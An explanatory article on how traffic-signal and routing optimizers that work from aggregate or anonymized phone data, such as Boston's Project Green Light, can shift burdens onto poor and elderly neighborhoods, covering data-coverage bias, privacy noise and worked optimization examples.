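# How Infrastructure Optimized on Aggregate Data Can Burden Poor and Elderly Neighborhoods

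## What does it mean for an optimizer to concentrate harm on a neighborhood?

Infrastructure optimization is the use of software to decide how a city's physical services run, such as how long a traffic light stays green, which streets a navigation app sends drivers down, where a waste depot goes, or how many fire companies a district keeps. The software, called an optimizer, searches for the plan that minimizes or maximizes a stated objective, such as total travel time. It often works from aggregate data, which are counts or averages for an area and a period, not records of individuals. Transport departments and utilities have used such tools for decades. Newer ones use machine learning, and some draw their data from the phones in people's cars.

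A plan with the best total can still leave some neighborhoods worse off than before. Sometimes those neighborhoods are poor or have many elderly residents, even though nobody entered income or age into the software. Showing that this can happen is easier than establishing how often it does and how much of it comes from the software rather than the city itself.

### Boston's traffic signals

Boston uses one such system daily. In 2024 its transportation department began taking advice on signal timing from Project Green Light, a Google Research system. City engineers had retimed or coordinated 114 intersections by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* places them in 20 neighborhoods, including Roxbury and Dorchester as well as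 Back Bay. The total has since grown to more than a quarter of Boston's 900 signalized intersections, or more than 225, according to Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former chief of streets, in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*.

The data come from Google Maps. The city does not supply its signal plans, so Google's software infers them from how phones move through the junction. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, it works out the length of the cycle, how the green time is divided between directions, and whether neighboring lights are coordinated. It then models the usual pattern of stops and waits, looks for a better timing, and puts a suggestion on a dashboard. A typical suggestion moves five seconds from one phase of the signal to another. Boston extended the green by seven seconds at one light near the North End and by three seconds at another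 nearby, according to Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025). An engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and a few weeks later the software reports how traffic changed. According to the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page, any driving trends that reach the city are aggregated, anonymized, and protected by differential privacy, a technique that limits how far any published figure can depend on one person's record.

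The system uses data on vehicle movements to decide how many seconds each light stays green. Its objective is mostly to reduce stops, delay and the resulting emissions. That objective also determines where the system is used, because Google Research chooses intersections by the expected size of the improvement.

Boston adds its own constraints, which are conditions that every permitted plan must meet regardless of the effect on the objective. For example, city standards give a 45-foot crosswalk at least 20 seconds of crossing time however many cars are waiting, enough for someone who walks 2.25 feet per second. Engineers also apply judgment that no rule captures. Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a longer signal cycle beside a train station, which might help traffic but would keep pedestrians, the street's main users, waiting.

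The city reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5% at the intersections retimed in the pilot's second phase. Engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations, either because nothing improved or because something got worse. This is a useful safeguard, but it works one intersection at a time. Franklin-Hodge notes that the system does no full corridor or network analysis, and that a change that looks good locally can push queues to intersections with less room for them.

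### Burdens and who bears them

An optimizer can improve its overall score while harming one neighborhood. In an invented example, a main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and a side street carries 200. Moving a few seconds of green light from the side street to the main road saves each driver on the main road 3 seconds but delays each driver on the side street by 10. Main road drivers save 3,600 seconds an hour and side street drivers lose 2,000, so total delay falls by 1,600 seconds an hour. An optimizer that minimizes total delay will always make this change. The side street's added delay is a burden, meaning a harm or loss of service that a plan places on a neighborhood. The total leaves out pedestrians unless someone decides to count them.

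A vulnerable neighborhood is an area whose residents suffer more from a given burden or are less able to avoid it. Waiting ten more seconds is a small nuisance to a driver but a greater burden to an eighty-year-old standing on ice at the curb. A household with two cars can easily cope with a bus cut that strands its neighbors. Some areas also face greater risks to begin with. In an analysis of ambulance data for Streetsblog Massachusetts, Christian MilNeil (2025) reported that residents of mostly Black and Latino neighborhoods in Boston are about four times as likely to be struck by a car while walking as residents of mostly white ones. That gap matters when deciding whether to speed up traffic, even if signal timing did not cause it.

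"Unfair to a neighborhood" can mean two things. Concentration is how unevenly a burden falls across areas, whoever lives in them. One simple measure is the worst-hit area's share divided by the average share. Disparity is how much more heavily the burden falls on areas with more poor, elderly or minority residents. Suppose a city has five areas of 1,000 people each, with poverty rates of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent, and a new routing plan must send 100 trucks an hour through them.

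| Trucks per hour | All through the middle area | Spread, with a tilt | All through the poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area with 40% poor | 0 | 28 | 100 |
| Area with 30% poor | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Area with 20% poor | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Area with 10% poor | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Area with 0% poor | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Worst area divided by average | 5.0 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Trucks passing the average poor resident | 20 | 24 | 40 |
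| Trucks passing the average other resident | 20 | 19 | 15 |

Sending every truck through the middle area is the most concentrated plan possible, but it creates no disparity, because a fifth of the city's poor and a fifth of everyone else live there. The tilted plan has little concentration, since the worst-hit area gets only 1.4 times the average, but the average poor resident lives with 26% more trucks than the average resident who is not poor. Disparity between areas does require some unevenness, and could not arise if every area got exactly 20 trucks. A cap of 30 trucks per area would rule out both extreme plans but allow the tilted one, despite its disparity.

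Real pollution data also show that inequality among individuals differs from inequality between groups. *Three Measures of Environmental Inequality* (Boyce et al.) used US Environmental Protection Agency estimates of exposure to industrial air toxics to calculate three measures for each state. The first was the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 when everybody breathes the same amount to nearly 1 when one person breathes it all, regardless of who the people are. The other two were the ratio of minority residents' median exposure to that of non-Hispanic whites, and the ratio of poor households' median exposure to that of other households. The states ranked considerably differently depending on the measure. A city therefore needs both kinds of measure to show how unequal exposure is and which groups are exposed to more.

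### Why removing names does not remove the pattern

Anonymity keeps individuals from being picked out, but people with similar incomes still tend to live near one another because of rents, zoning, inheritance and a long history of housing discrimination. People also cluster by age, though less sharply, in senior housing and on streets where the owners bought forty years ago and stayed. When a plan assigns a burden to a census tract, a small area that the US census uses for its counts, the burden falls on whoever lives there.

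In New York, median household income runs from about $44,500 in the poorest fifth of tracts to about $182,000 in the richest, according to the Nova SBE Public Policy Institute's *The Short-run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025). An optimizer's choices can correlate with income even if it has no income data, as long as one of its inputs, such as land price, car traffic or the number of past requests for service, differs between rich and poor areas.

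Google's research shows that data aggregated by area can give a fair picture of the residents without using their names. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) describes a model built from maps, how busy places are, search trends, weather and air quality, all aggregated by postal code and county. The model produces a list of numbers for each area that other programs can use, and the researchers used these numbers to help predict unemployment and poverty. The product version, documented in Google's *Population Dynamics Insights*, gives each US postal code 330 numbers. The first 128 summarize what people there search for, such as "luxury goods" and "flu symptoms".

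The link also helps people check a system. The University of Washington's *I-405 Express Toll Lanes Analysis* used data from more than 16 million trips on a toll road near Seattle. Researchers replaced each account or license plate with a scrambled code and matched the codes to census block groups, which are smaller than tracts. This let them estimate who gained from the lanes without identifying anyone. Richer households gained more in total because they drove there more, but poorer households gained more per trip.

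All of this holds for areas and only loosely for the people in them. A poor tract contains some comfortable households, so inferring a person's circumstances from the area's average is a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy. *Measuring Environmental Inequality* (2016) warns of it and tests how much the measured inequality of pollution changes with the size of the map unit. Some residents also barely appear in location data.

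### What each kind of evidence can prove

Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would switch an optimizer on in some randomly chosen neighborhoods, leave it off in others, and follow the residents for years. The existing evidence is of four kinds, which differ in how well they can show whether software moved a burden onto a poor or elderly neighborhood.

Field evaluation is the most informative method. Researchers compare how outcomes change after a system is deployed with how they change in comparable places that did not get it, so the results include how people actually reacted. But the results cover only the outcomes and months the researchers studied.

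Past uses of models can provide evidence of real consequences, which simulations cannot. In the 1970s, New York City's use of response-time models in decisions to close fire companies had consequences for actual districts. But this is a single city in a decade when much else was going wrong, and historians have to reconstruct the model's part in it afterwards.

Simulation is best at showing how a harm arises. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) tested seven ways of adjusting signals at 28 of the 39 signalized intersections in a model of downtown Denver. Each method started from the same day and ran for 60 simulated days while drivers changed their routes. A real city could not repeat the same two months for each method, but simulated drivers behave only as the programmer assumed. A narrow setting also limits what a simulation can show. *FairSCOSCA*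 (2026) tests fairer signal control on five intersections in Esslingen am Neckar, Germany, calibrated to a single afternoon's traffic. One of its fairness measures compares the main road with the side roads that feed it, but the test does not consider who lives along them.

New York's toll on driving into central Manhattan, which began in January 2025, gives some idea of how far a forecast can miss. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the toll, had forecast that the toll would increase pollution. Komanoff (2026), in *Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality*, interprets the city health department's later measurements as refuting this forecast. Komanoff, a traffic modeler, had disputed the forecast from the start, so he is hardly neutral. But the early field evaluation of the toll also found no detectable change in fine particles, though its estimates were imprecise.

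The record of where companies and officials put landfills and incinerators is the least direct evidence about software, since people made those choices. But it shows real burdens over decades and provides a baseline that an optimizer has to beat. Human planners can also make things worse. One study on Google Research's list of publications tracked actual changes to signal plans at over 9,900 intersections in 10 cities and found that many of the changes increased delay.

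### Field evaluations by income or age

There appears to be no published field evaluation of AI signal timing that reports effects by neighborhood income or age. Boston worked with the traffic-data company INRIX to evaluate its signal changes, and the city's release gives results for particular intersections and averages across them. Florida studied adaptive signals in eight cities before and after installation, and the main result in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Implementation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Florida* (2021) is a 9.36% overall drop in travel time along corridors. A newer entry from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) covers an AI controller at a single busy intersection in San Anselmo, California. These measures are useful to traffic engineers, but they cannot show whether the changes burdened nearby streets.

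Road tolls are the nearest substitute. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) uses anonymized Google Maps speeds to compare New York after the toll with a weighted blend of other US cities, and sorts census tracts by income. Speeds on local roads rose by a similar amount in every income fifth, and trips into the toll zone from every fifth sped up by 8 to 9%. Yet average speeds on roads within the Bronx fell by 2.5%. These measurements illustrate the distinction between disparity and concentration, since income groups can gain equally while one borough loses. The revised paper, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, lowers the speed gain inside the zone from 15% to 11%.

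The Bronx figure is open to argument. Komanoff (2025), in *Data Show South Bronx Isn't Seeing Increased Traffic From Congestion Pricing*, found no statistically significant change in speeds in Mott Haven and Port Morris, two heavily burdened neighborhoods at the borough's southern end, and took this as proof that traffic had not grown. The result doesn't prove this, because a real change may be too small for the data to detect, and speed is only a proxy for the number of vehicles.

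The New York toll, however, is a fixed price list with no optimizer behind it. The toll road near Seattle is a closer match, because an algorithm resets its prices every five minutes to keep the express lanes at 45 miles an hour or more for 90 percent of tolled hours. Its price ceiling, $10 at the time of the study, is a constraint in the strict sense. In *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, Cook and Li (2023) combined the toll records with a model of how drivers choose, and compared the result with a road of the same width and no tolls. Drivers from the poorest quarter of the income range gained the most, about $5,000 a day in total. Drivers on one of the shortest stretches, who were relatively well off, lost about $3,200 a day. These figures assume that the toll revenue is returned to the public. Before that revenue is counted, drivers as a group were $29,100 a day worse off.

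New York City's *Equity and Street Safety* shows that cities can report in this way. It breaks down street-safety projects and traffic deaths by neighborhood poverty and race, and finds that deaths fell most steeply in neighborhoods where about 80% of residents are Asian, Black or Hispanic. Reporting by age is more limited. The toll studies group places by income, and Caltrans, California's transportation department, still lists the effect of tolls on elderly travelers as a topic that needs research.

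## Who is missing from anonymous location data?

Project Green Light and similar systems use the movements of phones, so they can only account for people whose phones report their location. Coverage is the share of an area's residents or trips that a dataset records. A plan that divides buses or clinics between areas depends on their relative sizes, so low coverage does little harm if it is equally low everywhere, but uneven coverage distorts the comparison. If the data include 10% of the people in one neighborhood and 5% in another, a crowd in the first will appear twice as large as a crowd of the same size in the second.

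### From a phone to an area count

Coverage depends first on who owns a smartphone. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Guha and colleagues, 2020) cites Pew Research Center figures for 2019, when 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned one but only 53% of those over 65 did. Differences by race were small, at 82% of white, 80% of Latino and 79% of Black Americans. Ownership has since risen to about 91% of US adults, according to a 2024 Pew survey cited in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025), but younger, richer and college-educated people are still more likely to own one.

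To appear in the data, a smartphone owner must also use an app that passes locations to a data company. SafeGraph, whose US data many researchers used during the Covid-19 pandemic, gets locations from navigation, weather and social media apps but does not disclose which ones. Some older people use a smartphone mainly to make calls, so they run few such apps.

Consent also limits who appears in the data. *Exposure to infection when accessing groceries reveals racial and socioeconomic inequities* reports that each app asks its users for permission, and that the phone records locations only while at least one partner app is open. *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020* notes that phones drop in and out of the data as people install apps or change their settings. There is little evidence on how consent varies with age or income, and it could be more common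 among older or younger people and richer or poorer ones.

Even among people who appear in the data, some contribute far more location records than others. Den Nijs and colleagues studied about 2 million phone users in the ten largest US cities in April 2019. In New York, 20% of users produced about 60% of the records. Poorer census tracts produced fewer records per person than the median tract, by as much as 13% in New York, 14.5% in Phoenix and 4.9% in San Jose. Tracts with many Black residents also produced fewer.

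Analysts usually discard sparse location records as noise, and how many people this removes depends on the filter. Den Nijs and colleagues required roughly one record a day, and their filters removed only 2.25% of users. Other rules remove far more. To count residents, analysts have to estimate where each phone's owner lives, usually from where the phone is at night. *A systematic machine learning approach to measure and assess biases* (Cabrera and Rowe, 2025) used data from a company that collects locations from about 26% of UK smartphones. The study counted a place as home only if more than half of a phone's night-time records were there, and in a week of data it could assign homes to 1.5 million phones, or around 2% of the population. A rule like this also tends to put night-shift workers' homes at their workplaces.

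Finally the company adds up the phones in each area. It may withhold small totals or add random noise before anyone outside sees them.

### The North Carolina voters

Finding out who is missing requires a true count of visitors to compare with the location data, and most places have none. Coston and colleagues found one in North Carolina's voter files, which list each voter's age, race and precinct, and whether the person voted at a polling place on election day. The researchers could work out how many people voted at a given church or fire station on election day in November 2018, and how old they were. They matched 539,607 voters at 558 polling places to SafeGraph's visit counts for the same buildings. The matched voters were about a third of those in the file, but were similar to the whole group in age and race.

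Polling places also have visitors who are not voting. To remove them, the researchers subtracted the average SafeGraph traffic on the day before and the day after from the election-day traffic. They left out schools, where traffic varies too much for this to work. They then divided the remaining visits by the true number of voters to get the coverage of each polling place.

Polling places with more voters in the election tended to have more extra phones in the data. The rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 would mean that ranking the places by voters and by extra phones gave the same order. But the phone counts were a very rough measure of turnout. Polling places with 20 extra phones had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

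Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). These correlations are weak, and the buildings could have produced them, since older people might happen to vote in places where SafeGraph counts visits badly all year. So the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, when any link with the voters' age or race had to come from the building. For both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of those 40 days. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 41, or 0.024, the strongest result possible with 40 comparison days.

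They then asked what would happen if a health department handed out masks in proportion to phone traffic. They split the polling places at the median share of voters over 65 and again at the median share of non-white voters.

| Polling places | Share by phone data | Share by actual voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, whiter | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
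| Older, whiter | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Almost all the loss falls on places whose voters are both older and less white. Older, whiter places gained slightly, so a check on age alone would have found a shortfall of about 18% for older places, half the loss in older, less white ones. The undercount could also lead an optimizer to put a burden on older, less white places if it weighed harm by the number of people recorded there.

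These shares imply that coverage in the younger, whiter places was about twice that in the older, less white ones. Stanford HAI's *Finding the COVID-19 Victims that Big Data Misses* (2021), an article about the same study, reports a gap of more than four times. The larger figure probably compares the quarters of polling places at either extreme, which the study also mapped, instead of halves. Both figures can be right, but the 37% loss is based on the twofold gap.

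The study covers one company's data for one state on one day. It shows that places where older and non-white people vote have low coverage, but it cannot show that the missing visitors were the older and non-white ones. It also assumes that older voters were no more likely than usual to leave their phones at home on election day, which the researchers would have needed another dataset to check. Another assumption, which cannot be tested, is that election day did not change the number of other visitors differently at different polling places, for example because buildings with older voters closed to the public that day. For a city dividing up services by area, though, the cause of low coverage hardly matters, because poor reception in a rural district with many retired people would lead to the same misallocation as retired people without phones.

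### Where the bias is weak or reversed

Later work on SafeGraph's data found much less bias. *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) compared the company's phones with census figures for the whole United States from 2018 to 2022. On average, SafeGraph tracked 7.5 phones per 100 residents. Most groups were within about 5% of proportional representation in the typical state. People over 65 were slightly over-represented from 2020 to 2022, by around 2% in the median state. Low-income households were also slightly over-represented in 2022. Black residents went from 9% over-represented in 2018 to 7% under-represented in 2022.

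The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues' method cannot detect some of what the voter study found. They had no information about the phones' owners, so they gave each phone the average profile of its home block group. If a quarter of a block group's residents are over 65 and none of them has a smartphone, the method still counts a quarter of the block group's phones as belonging to people over 65. It can detect that a neighborhood has too few phones in the data, but not which of its residents are missing.

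Their results are also less reassuring at the scale on which cities plan, because a dataset that is excellent for comparing counties can be poor for choosing between two neighborhoods. Population explained 97% of the variation in phone counts between urban counties in 2019, but only 47% between urban census tracts. By 2022 the tract figure had fallen to 38%.

In the United Kingdom, the direction of the bias depends on the data source. Cabrera and Rowe proposed measuring coverage without individual records, by dividing the number of users in an area by its census population, and then checking which kinds of area have low coverage. They applied this method to four UK datasets. Facebook covered about 2% to 14% of residents, depending on the district, and its coverage was higher in rural districts and in those with more people in routine jobs. In contrast, one of the two datasets that combined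 many apps had lower coverage in rural districts, in those with more people in routine jobs, and in those with more people in their sixties. Combining apps did not reliably reduce the bias.

Mexico has wider gaps. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Facebook and a multi-app supplier with the census in 2,478 municipalities. In the multi-app data, a municipality with ten times the population had on average more than twice the coverage, while on Facebook the difference was about 7%. Municipalities with low coverage in the multi-app data also clustered in large connected regions, so a planner who used neighboring municipalities to fill a gap would often find them undercounted too. Income and internet access explained the most bias in the multi-app data, while age and population structure mattered more for Facebook.

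*Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (Ferres and Gauvin, 2026) found that the richest people in Santiago, Chile, were the most under-represented in its sample of one phone company's 2016 call records. The top income group made up 31% of the population but only 14% of the users. The study kept only people who made at least one call a day, at a time when many Chileans had already moved to WhatsApp, so the sample is unusual. The company's income labels are also a different measure from the census-based ones, which may account for part of the gap.

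The pattern also varies within a single country. In San Antonio, tracts with many college graduates produced up to 25% more location records than the median tract, while in New York they produced up to 7% fewer. When den Nijs and colleagues trained a model of the bias on one city, it usually did worse in another. A city therefore has to check its own data, and a vendor's national bias report is a poor substitute. Results can also depend on the data source. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling* ran the same disease model on four sources of travel data for Zambia and got different estimates of how many districts measles would reach. Ridership and complaint records, which cities also use to measure need, have gaps too.

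### Small counts and added noise

Privacy protection causes another kind of loss, because providers withhold an area's figure when the count falls below a minimum called the suppression threshold. According to Cabrera and Rowe, Meta drops counts under 10 from its Facebook population data, adds random noise, and blends each map square with its neighbors.

A minimum count for publishing data can turn a modest coverage gap into a complete one. Suppose 240 people are out in each of two neighborhoods at noon. The data cover 7.5% of them in the first neighborhood, or 18 phones, and half that share in the second, or 9 phones. If the provider withholds counts below 10, it publishes 18 for the first neighborhood and nothing for the second. If the city's software then treats the blank as zero, the city will plan as if no one were out in the second neighborhood.

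Differential privacy replaces the cut-off with random noise. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e to the power epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1 that is about 11%, so an outsider learns very little about whether any one person is in the data. Publishers usually meet this condition for a count by adding a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, whose average size is 1 divided by epsilon. An epsilon of 0.1 therefore means a typical error of 10 people.

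An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000, but it can deprive a small area of a service. Suppose a city runs a shuttle for every area with at least 50 residents who cannot walk to a bus stop, but sees only noisy counts. One area has 60 such residents and another has 600, so both should qualify.

| Epsilon | Typical error | Chance the area with 60 loses its shuttle | Chance the area with 600 loses its shuttle |
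|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 person | 0.002% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 people | 18% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 people | 45% | 0.2% |

An area with 40 eligible residents has the same 18% chance of getting a shuttle it does not qualify for, so the noise is not biased against small areas. But it makes their results depend on chance far more than those of large areas. Size here means the number of people in the group the city is counting, and an area of 3,000 people may contain only 60 who are old, poor and far from a bus.

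US law requires some counties and towns to print election materials in a minority language, depending on census counts of who speaks it. In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019) simulated how adding noise to those counts would change which places qualify. They added noise to the counts for the 175 places that qualified for Spanish and applied the legal rule 1,000 times. At an epsilon of 0.1, Maricopa County, Arizona, with more than 4 million people, qualified every time, while Knox County, Texas, with fewer than 4,000, qualified 63% of the time. At an epsilon of 10, all 175 places qualified in more than 95% of runs.

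They also tried a more sophisticated algorithm that pools similar places before it adds noise. At the strictest privacy setting, it cut the total error in the counts by 30%. But a few places that qualified for the ballots were denied them in every run, because the algorithm had pooled them with places that did not qualify. So an algorithm chosen for its low total error can be worse for the worst-off places.

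Small places gain on average under a different rule. The federal Title I program divides school money in proportion to each district's number of poor children. Noise can push a tiny district's count below zero, and the simulation rounded negative counts up to zero. This rounding shrinks the largest downward errors but leaves the upward errors unchanged, so it raises small districts' average share. At an epsilon of 0.1, the smallest districts in Michigan received about ten times their proper share on average, though in some years a small district would get nothing. The largest districts lost 0.05%. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) proves that several such allotment rules are inherently unfair when officials apply them to differentially private census data.

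### What corrections can recover

The simplest correction is to divide each count by its coverage rate. If 9 phones represent 3.75% of the people present, there were 240 people. This requires a known coverage rate, which census data can provide for residents but not for the crowd on a street at noon. Dividing also cannot restore a figure the provider has withheld, and it magnifies noise. At 3.75% coverage, an error of 10 phones becomes an error of about 267 people.

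Analysts can also weight by age and race. Coston and colleagues suggest this but doubt it would capture the combined effect they found, in which older non-white places lose far more than age or race alone would predict. They also want SafeGraph to disclose its source apps, since analysts know a good deal about who uses apps such as Snapchat.

A more careful method is regression with post-stratification, which pollsters use to get state results from unrepresentative surveys. Ferres and Gauvin applied it to Santiago. They fitted a model that predicts how widely a person travels from income group, gender and borough, then predicted travel for each of 3,282 combinations of district, income group and gender. They averaged these predictions, weighting each by its census population, so that a group with few phones counts at its true size. The estimated travel range fell from 24.2 to 20.2 kilometers,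 or 16.6%. They acknowledge that some of the drop comes from a change in the type of average, not from correcting for who was missing.

Most cities will not have income labels for phone users, so the researchers also tested a version of the model that used only where people lived. It overcorrected the overall figure slightly, to 19.4 kilometers, but recovered only 47% of the correction for the poorest group. Home location can stand in for income only to the extent that rich and poor people live apart, and it is least accurate for the people a fairness check most needs to describe. Even the full model gives an estimate, and the researchers tested it on boroughs they had held back, not against a separate survey of how people travel.

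Another approach is to change who goes into the training data. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited a model that predicts where people will go next, trained on 4.9 million phone users in Texas. For each user, the model made 20 guesses about the coming week, and at least one was right for an estimated 39.0% of white users and 33.5% of Black users. The estimates are based on the racial mix of each user's home postal area. Grouping users by county instead made the total disparity look about two-fifths smaller, another case of large map units hiding a gap. The researchers then picked training users in batches, favoring groups for which the model performed poorly. This cut the disparity by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy, but mostly while the training set was still small.

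Planners can also change the decision rule instead of the data. For the language ballots, Pujol and colleagues calculated how likely each place was to qualify given its noisy count, and granted the ballots whenever that probability passed a chosen level. At an epsilon of 1, this raised the worst-placed county or town's chance of correct treatment from about 54% to 80%, but it also raised the number of places wrongly required to print the materials from 334 to 870. The method works only if the agency publishes exactly what kind of noise it added.

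As den Nijs and colleagues point out, post-stratification corrects for how many people from a group are in the data, but not for how little is recorded about each of them. Every weighting scheme also assumes that the people in the data behave like the people they stand for. A 75-year-old who shares her location through a navigation app probably gets around more than a neighbor of the same age who has no smartphone. Giving her a weight of ten counts her as ten people who all travel the way she does.

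## Why does minimizing a total load the same places?

Undercounting the people in a neighborhood does the most damage when it changes which neighborhood has the lowest cost in an optimizer's calculation. In an invented city, each of 900 daily trucks must pass through one of three neighborhoods, Low, Mid or Hill, and each neighborhood has room for 600. The route through Low is the shortest and flattest, so driving costs least there. Low's residents are also older and poorer than those in Mid and Hill, so the same exhaust makes more of them ill.

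| Cost per truck | Low | Mid | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | $9 | $10 | $12 |
| Health harm | $6 | $3 | $2 |
| Total | $15 | $13 | $14 |

These differences are small. The $3 gap in driving cost between Low and Hill is less than seven minutes of a truck driver's time at $27.20 an hour, the rate that *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (White, 2016) set for US Department of Transportation appraisals.

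If the planner enters only driving cost, the optimizer sends 600 trucks through Low and the other 300 through Mid. Driving then costs $8,400 a day, but the trucks also cause $4,500 of health harm, so the true total is $12,900. If the planner adds health harm to the objective, Low gets no trucks, Mid gets 600 and Hill gets 300, for a total of $12,000. But if the health data miss half the harm in Low, its apparent cost falls from $15 a truck to $12, and the optimizer again sends 600 trucks through Low and 300 through Mid.

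| What the objective counts | Low | Mid | Hill | Total the software reports | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 600 | 300 | 0 | $8,400 | $12,900 |
| Driving and all health harm | 0 | 600 | 300 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Driving, but only half of Low's harm | 600 | 300 | 0 | $11,100 | $12,900 |
| Driving, but only half of everyone's harm | 300 | 600 | 0 | $10,500 | $12,300 |

The undercount in Low makes the city as a whole worse off. The software reports that its plan saves $900 a day compared with the plan based on full data, but the true total is $900 a day higher. Correcting the data protects Low's residents and lowers the total, so the city does not have to give up efficiency for fairness. But truck operators then pay $1,200 a day more than under the plan based on the undercount, and Mid's traffic doubles.

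An error of less than half is enough. Low gets 300 trucks once the data miss more than a sixth of its harm, and 600 once they miss more than a third. If a city scaled health harm by phone counts, a shortfall like the 37% at North Carolina's older, less white polling places would give Low 600 trucks, even if the counts in Mid and Hill were accurate.

Undercounting harm by the same share everywhere also hurts Low, as the last row shows. The planner counts the full cost of driving but only half the harm to residents, so the place with cheap driving and high harm looks better than it is. Equal coverage is enough for dividing a fixed budget between areas, but not for weighing residents' health against truckers' costs.

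Accurate data help Low but don't spread the trucks more evenly. In every row, the busiest neighborhood gets 600 trucks against an average of 300, a concentration of 2.0. With full data, the busiest neighborhood is Mid.

### Why the optimizer fills one place at a time

The optimizer in this example solves a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. If L, M and H are the numbers of trucks in each neighborhood, it minimizes 15L + 13M + 14H, subject to L + M + H = 900 and each variable being between 0 and 600.

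From an even split of 300 trucks each, moving one truck from Low to Mid saves $2. Because the cost per truck is fixed, each additional truck moved saves another $2 until Low is empty or Mid is full. The same reasoning applies to any two neighborhoods with different costs, so the cheapest plan never leaves both partly filled. The permitted plans form a hexagon whose corners are the six ways of assigning 600, 300 and 0 trucks to the three neighborhoods, and a linear objective always has a minimum at a corner. The even split is at the center, so it can tie for cheapest only if all three neighborhoods have the same cost per truck.

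The pattern holds for a city with 300 neighborhoods. If planners have one total to place and each neighborhood has a capacity, at least one of the cheapest plans leaves at most one neighborhood partly filled and every other neighborhood full or empty. Each additional citywide constraint, such as a cap on total emissions, allows at most one more partly filled neighborhood.

Only the order of the costs matters. The optimizer would send Low the same 600 trucks whether Low was a cent or $5 cheaper than Mid. Distances, slopes and land prices hardly change from day to day, so software that solves the problem again each morning picks the same streets. Software that sends computing jobs to whichever data center is cheapest to run works the same way.

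Facilities that cannot be divided among all neighborhoods, such as waste transfer stations, concentrate burdens even more. Two half-size stations usually cost more than one large one.

### When each extra truck costs more than the last

The argument fails when the cost per truck rises with the number of trucks, usually because each extra truck adds to congestion and slows the others. Health harm per truck may also rise. Suppose that in each neighborhood the first truck does almost no harm, the 300th does the amount in the first table, and the 600th does twice that, while driving costs stay fixed. The cheapest plan then sends 242 trucks through Low, 383 through Mid and 275 through Hill. One more truck would add $13.83 in any of the three, so moving a truck from one to another wouldn't lower the total.

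Rising costs spread the trucks more evenly, so concentration falls from 2.0 to about 1.3. Errors in the data also do less damage. Missing half of Low's harm now raises its traffic from 242 trucks to 414, rather than from 0 to 600, as it did under fixed costs. But even with perfect data, Low now gets 242 trucks instead of none, so rising costs don't protect the people whom trucks hurt most.

If harm levels off as traffic grows, residents of a street with 500 trucks a day may barely notice another ten, while residents of a quiet street would notice them. An optimizer that accounted for this would send even more traffic down the noisy street than one that assumed every truck does the same harm.

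The software uses the harm curve the planner enters, even if the true curve is different, and official values are mostly linear. Under White's guidance, analysts value every saved minute equally, however long the trip. Some research suggests that very small savings are worth almost nothing to travelers, but White found no persuasive evidence of where a threshold would lie, and any government action is the sum of many small changes. Valuing minutes equally is a reasonable way to handle thin evidence, but it means that a ten-minute delay for one bus passenger counts the same as a one-minute delay for ten drivers.

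### Harms with no price, or the same price everywhere

An optimizer counts a harm as zero if it has no dollar value. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Riesenberg, 2026), a presentation for applicants to a federal freight and highway program, gives the example of an imaginary $50 million project to separate a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. At $13.7 million per death, the safety benefit is $9.59 million a year. Sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait is worth $403,155 a year, at $21.80 per person per hour. Over ten years, with future sums discounted at 7% a year, the project returns about $1.40 for every dollar spent. If the applicant had left out the deaths and counted only the delay, it would return less than six cents.

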